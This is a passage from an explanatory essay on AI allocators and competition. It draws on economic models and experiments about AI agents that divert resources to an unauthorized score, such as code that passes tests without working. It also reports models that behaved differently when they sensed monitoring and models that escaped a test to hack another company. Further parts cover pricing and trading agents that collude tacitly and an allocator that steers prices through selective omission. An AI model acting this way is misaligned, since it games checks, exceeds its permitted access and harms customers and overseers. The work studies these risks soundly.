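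The harder case is a model that recommends both rivals. In the earlier example, two companies each have a founder with 60%. Suppose a million savers hold the other 40% of both, all following the same model and holding identical portfolios. Each saver owns only 0.00004% of each company, so the weight on the rival's profit is practically zero. If the model also voted all the savers' shares as one block, to maximize the combined value of both companies, the weight would be 0.31, even though no one's portfolio had changed.

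(Without the founders, the formula gives a weight of 1 even if the savers never coordinate, but managers are unlikely to act on what a million small shareholders own elsewhere.)

An ordinary investment chatbot has neither the objective nor the votes in this example. It answers one client at a time, and a good answer for that client doesn't depend on the profits of the companies that other clients own. The clients may also have conflicting interests, since one can profit by selling a stock to another just before it falls. The same model therefore has different effects depending on what it recommends and who controls the votes:

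| What the savers do on the model's advice | Effect on trading | Effect on competition between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the same index fund | Steady demand for the whole market | Weaker, if the fund's manager uses its influence that way |
| Buy one rival but not the other | Large shared bets on one company | Stronger, if these shareholders have any influence |
| Buy both rivals and vote separately or not at all | Shared bets on the industry | Probably little change |
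| Buy both rivals and let the model vote for their combined value | Shared bets on the industry | Weaker |

Even without shareholder votes, a model could influence companies if its recommendations moved enough money. An executive whose pay depends on the stock price would want the model to keep recommending the company. Carlin and colleagues' findings suggest that the easiest way to do this today would be to get the company into the news more often. That gives executives a reason to seek publicity, but not to compete less aggressively with their rivals. This could change if models began to favor companies in industries where customers keep paying high prices, because an executive who started a price war might then lose the recommendation.

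## A model of one AI system directing many firms' resources

An investment chatbot can influence companies only through the people who follow its advice. But companies have also begun to let AI agents direct some of their resources, and one provider could run those agents for many companies. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models what happens when the agents' goals differ from the owners'. It also examines whether the problem grows as one AI system serves a larger share of the economy. The resource in the model is computing capacity, not investors' money, so applying its results to AI allocators is an inference.

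### Profit and a score the owner doesn't value

Each company in the model owns some AI capacity. Its agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that earns the agent a score. Capacity used for the unauthorized task is "diverted." For example, a coding agent might spend capacity on getting software to pass its tests instead of making the software work. The company knows its agent's objective but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

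The agent's objective is the sum of two parts:

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here *b* is the amount of diverted capacity, and ψ (psi) measures how much the agent values the score. Each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before, and b₀ controls how quickly this gain shrinks. *m* is the fraction of profit the company can expect to keep after allowing for a common loss, an event that destroys some of every company's output.

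A common loss becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. One agent's unauthorized actions may damage other companies' systems, or a failure may spread through software that many companies share. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes an example of the first from July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models got onto the open internet and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to the test.

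An agent stops diverting when another unit of capacity would add as much to its objective through profit as through the score:

ψ ÷ (b₀ + b) = m × γY/a

The left side is the value of a little more diversion. On the right, *a* is the capacity left for useful work, *Y* is output, and γ (gamma) is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work increases by 1%.

### Scarcity, wages and common risk

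Prices restrain diversion because useful AI work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. In one of Pinter's exercises, workers receive 60% of income and γ is 0.10. If every agent cut its useful work by 10%, output and wages would fall by about 1%, and the last unit of useful work would add about 10% more to profit. Scarcity alone accounts for about 8 percentage points of that increase. The rest comes from lower wages, which make it cheaper to hire the people who work alongside the AI.

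Common risk has the opposite effect, because a common loss reduces profit but not the agent's score. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if its company loses its customers next year. When other agents divert more, a common loss becomes more likely, which makes useful work less attractive relative to pursuing the score. This effect would disappear if a loss reduced the score's value by the same proportion as profit.

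Which force wins depends on how bad the common loss is. Suppose diverting 10% of capacity creates a 2% chance of losing 18% of income. Expected income falls by only 0.36%, which is tiny next to the 10% rise in the value of useful work. Pinter also gives an extreme example, in which diverting 10% of capacity creates a 39% chance of losing 99% of income. That economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. (There is also a balance point at 35%, but it is unstable.)

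In the model, common ownership could also help by reducing overinvestment in AI. Each company ignores how its investment in AI affects wages and the risk to everyone else, so companies can install too much. In one example, they each install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people overall. An owner of every company would bear the common risk and so have a reason to hold back. This benefit is not guaranteed, because in a version with two industries, expanding AI in one can raise the value of useful work in the other and reduce total diversion.

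### When one controller serves many companies

So far each agent has been too small to affect wages or the chance of a common loss. Pinter then divides companies into equal groups and gives each group one controller, which directs all of its clients' AI capacity. The controller maximizes the sum of its clients' expected profits and scores. If each controller serves a share *s* of all companies, the condition for diversion becomes

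ψ ÷ (b₀ + b) = m × γY/a × [1 − sℓ + s(1 − ℓ)ea/γ]

where ℓ is the share of income that goes to workers, and *e* measures how fast expected income falls, in proportional terms, as total diversion rises. The brackets contain two new terms.

The first, −sℓ, comes from wages. When the controller does more useful work, its clients want more staff. This raises the wages that all its clients pay, so the controller gains less from useful work than a small agent would. Diverting capacity still reduces the clients' profits, but lower wages offset part of the loss.

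The second term, s(1 − ℓ)ea/γ, comes from common risk. A small agent has almost no effect on the chance of a common loss, but a controller with many clients endangers all of their profits when it diverts capacity. This gives the controller a reason to do more useful work. A universal owner has the same reason to oppose a bank's risky plan.

Both terms contain *s*, so the brackets can also be written as

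1 + s × [(1 − ℓ)ea/γ − ℓ]

At a given level of diversion, the controller's share therefore determines how large the net effect is, but not its direction. A larger share encourages diversion if the expression inside the new brackets is negative and discourages it if the expression is positive. The break-even point is

ea = γℓ ÷ (1 − ℓ)

With Pinter's values of 0.60 for ℓ and 0.10 for γ, the break-even value is 0.10 × 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 0.15. When nearly all capacity does useful work, the two terms cancel if diverting another 1% of it reduces expected income by about 0.15%.

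Pinter chose plausible numbers for the risk by asking four language models, Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to each give three assessments of an imaginary economy of 10,000 identical software companies. Their central answers put *ea* between about 0.007 and 0.034, less than a quarter of the break-even value. In all twelve cases, serving more companies through one controller would increase diversion. These numbers are illustrative, since the models were guessing about an imaginary economy and Pinter chose ℓ and γ without asking them.

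The effect can be large. With the inputs from the first Claude assessment, the controller's condition implies the following:

| Number of equal controllers | Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Ten | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Two | 20% | 1.9% |
| One | 45% | 4.4% |

Even with a single controller, output would be only about 6% lower than with very many controllers, because AI contributes little to production when γ is 0.10. The steep rise in diversion also depends on b₀. Pinter's survey exercise assumes that the value of an extra unit of score halves only once an agent has diverted as much capacity as its company owns. If the value instead halved once the agent had diverted 3% of that capacity, the lowest figure Pinter considers, a single controller would divert about 8%.

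More pessimistic assumptions can reverse the effect of concentration on diversion. Suppose agents divert 2% of capacity and a common loss would destroy 15% of income. Concentration would begin to reduce diversion if diverting 10% of capacity carried about a 10% chance of that loss. The language models' central estimates of that chance ranged from 0.5% to 2.5%, but their upper estimates ranged from 8% to 30%.

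Pinter illustrates the two effects with different values, 0.4 for ℓ and 0.2 for γ, and a common loss that destroys half of output. Break-even is then about 0.13, and concentration reduces diversion if diverting 10% of capacity carries more than about a 4% chance of a loss. The model suggests that one large AI system would be worse than many small ones when failures stay small and better when failures threaten everyone, so it doesn't support a general claim that either arrangement is safer.

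### One AI system and two separate owners

Pinter's controller affects wages and risk because it maximizes the sum of its clients' results. If the same provider served every company in the economy but made each decision for one client alone, taking wages and common risk as given, both new terms would disappear. The effects therefore depend on whether the system serves its clients jointly or separately, and the same distinction applies when an AI system votes shares.

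Suppose one person owns all of company A and another owns all of company B, its only rival. Because neither has a stake in the other's company, each company puts a weight of zero on the other's profit under the earlier formula. Both owners then let the same AI system cast their votes and set their companies' policies. The profit weights stay at zero if the system serves each owner separately, but if it maximizes the owners' combined profit, each company in effect puts a weight of 1 on the other's profit.

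| What the system maximizes | Profit weight | Price | Each owner's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner's profit separately | 0 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| The owners' combined profit | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

These figures come from the earlier quantity-setting market, where production costs nothing. The price rises by half, although no shares have changed hands.

Both owners gain here, so neither has a financial reason to complain, but that changes if the companies have different costs. Suppose A still produces at no cost but B pays 0.10 per unit. If the system serves the owners separately, A earns 0.134 and B earns 0.071. To maximize their combined profit, the system would shut B down and let A supply the whole market, earning 0.25. Unless A's owner shared the gain, B's owner would get nothing and would probably fire the system or sue. Maximizing combined profit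 is therefore easiest to sustain when the companies are similar or the system can compensate whoever loses.

A provider would also take a legal risk by openly combining rivals' interests, since a court could treat it as the hub of a conspiracy. But a system could come to serve clients jointly without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a provider trains a voting model to raise the average return of all its clients' portfolios because that seems a sensible measure of quality. Votes that soften competition between two clients' companies could raise that average, so the model might learn to favor them, even if its instructions later tell it to serve one client at a time. Nobody appears to have tested a commercial voting system for this tendency.

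### Misaligned objectives in an AI allocator

In the voting example, the provider trained the system on the wrong measure. AI researchers call this outer misalignment, meaning that the training goal differs from what people want. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it on.

Brunnermeier gives a financial example of inner misalignment. Developers train a trading system to earn high returns for the risk it takes, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds did well throughout that period, so the system may learn simply to hold them. It would then keep holding them when rates rise and the bonds lose value. Its record would look excellent until then, and a test on data from the same decades would not reveal the problem.

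Pinter's score could have many equivalents in an investment system. Suppose a fund manager's staff rate an AI system's voting reports, and the provider trains it on those ratings. The system might learn to write reports that staff find persuasive instead of finding the mistake in a merger agreement. Or a provider might reward a system for matching ISS's recommendations, in which case training would not encourage it to identify cases where ISS is wrong.

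Market prices would discourage some of this. If a misaligned allocator withheld capital from a good company, the company's shares would become cheap and other investors could profit by buying them. This restraint would weaken if the same system directed most other investors' money too. Prices do little to correct bad votes, because a fund that casts one earns the same return on the stock as every other shareholder.

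Testing a system before giving it control may not be enough. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models behaved differently when cues suggested that they were being monitored or tested. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. Researchers designed these experiments to provoke such behavior, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

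Pinter also considers companies that pay for checks on their agents, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for code that doesn't work. More checking reduces diversion, but when every company checks more, useful production expands and wages rise, which offsets part of the gain. Total spending on checks could therefore be too high or too low. In the model, however, people gain if companies shift a little of their spending from AI capacity to checks. For an AI allocator, that could mean paying for fewer automated reviews and having people examine more of them.

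### Separate pricing agents

Companies might avoid the risk of a joint objective by using a different AI system from their rivals. Experiments with pricing agents suggest that this would not always preserve competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two language-model agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next decision. Apart from seeing each other's prices, the agents could not communicate.

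Fish and colleagues told each agent, in plain language, to maximize its user's long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was a computer. If each unit costs $1, the demand formula in the experiment implies a price of about $1.47 when two sellers each maximize their profit for a single round. A monopolist who controlled both products would charge about $1.92.

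The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In the first set, they warned the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability." In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level under both sets. Under the first, profits came close to a monopolist's and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. So two companies with separate owners and separate agents could behave almost as though each put a weight of 1 on the other's profit.

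The agents' plans to avoid a price war were part of the reason. The researchers returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price." The agent then charged about 4 cents more per dollar of cost. Replacing the plans with a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. The written plans therefore affected the agents' prices rather than just explaining them afterward.

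The agents also responded to each other's prices. With the first set of instructions, a $1 price cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about 10 cents by the other in the next round, compared with about 2 cents with the second set. This is consistent with agents punishing price cuts, but the responses are small. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so other habits, such as keeping to prices that had worked before, may explain much of the result.

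The main experiment used GPT-4, but Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2, when different kinds of pricing agents competed, and when demand changed randomly. Real markets are more complicated, since new sellers can enter and customers can bargain. The researchers also cite a study by Adams and others that found markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. That fits the experiment, but companies that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways.

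Agents may also coordinate on something other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to sell and ended up dividing the market between them. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents used messages to collude.

An AI allocator could encourage high prices without favoring any company. It could advise every company in its portfolio to tell its pricing agent to protect long-run profitability, and never suggest mentioning undercutting. This would be a form of selective omission, and each piece of advice would look harmless. In the experiment, a change of about that size moved profits close to the monopoly level. This approach would also avoid much of the difficulty of influencing staff who set prices, because a company could change its agent's instructions in a few minutes.

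### AI traders that profit by holding back

Financial markets offer a second test. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated AI traders with private information about an asset's value. A trader who buys aggressively pushes the price toward the true value and reveals the information, so traders as a group earn more if they all hold back. The AI traders learned by trial and error and sustained higher profits than they would have earned under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent."

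The simulations produced this result in two ways. In some markets, the traders learned to hold back as long as prices suggested that others were doing the same, and to trade aggressively when prices suggested otherwise. This worked when there was little random trading to obscure what others were doing. The result also arose without this threat of retaliation, because learning algorithms can give up too soon on a strategy that did badly by chance. If all the traders abandon aggressive trading for this reason, they all earn more, even though none has learned to cooperate.

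The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement and the researchers say there isn't one. The objection matters in court, since section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, but less to the investors on the other side of the trades, who get worse prices with or without one.

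These experiments are better evidence about AI systems that set prices or trade than about systems that vote. A pricing agent can respond to a rival's price cut in the next round, and a trader can respond within seconds. Shareholders vote about once a year, on different questions each time, and a fund manager has no obvious way to punish another for a vote. AI systems from different providers might still vote alike because they were trained similarly, but the threat of retaliation would explain little of that similarity.

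### Wages, profits and human influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy and other institutions through the ordinary, step-by-step adoption of AI, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system. Companies and governments respond to people partly because they need their work, spending and support, and they will need these less as AI takes over more work and decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Pinter's model answers a small part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument by showing that prices can discourage AI agents from diverting resources even when owners can't control them directly. But the agents must still value profit, and the model assumes that people own every company and receive all wages and dividends, so it can't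 show whether people would keep that ownership and income. In one of Pinter's examples, the share of tasks that need human labor falls from 65% to 55% as AI takes over more of them. Diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity and output rises by about 5%, but wages fall by about 11%, so a worker who owned no shares would be worse off even though the AI agents were doing more of what their owners wanted.
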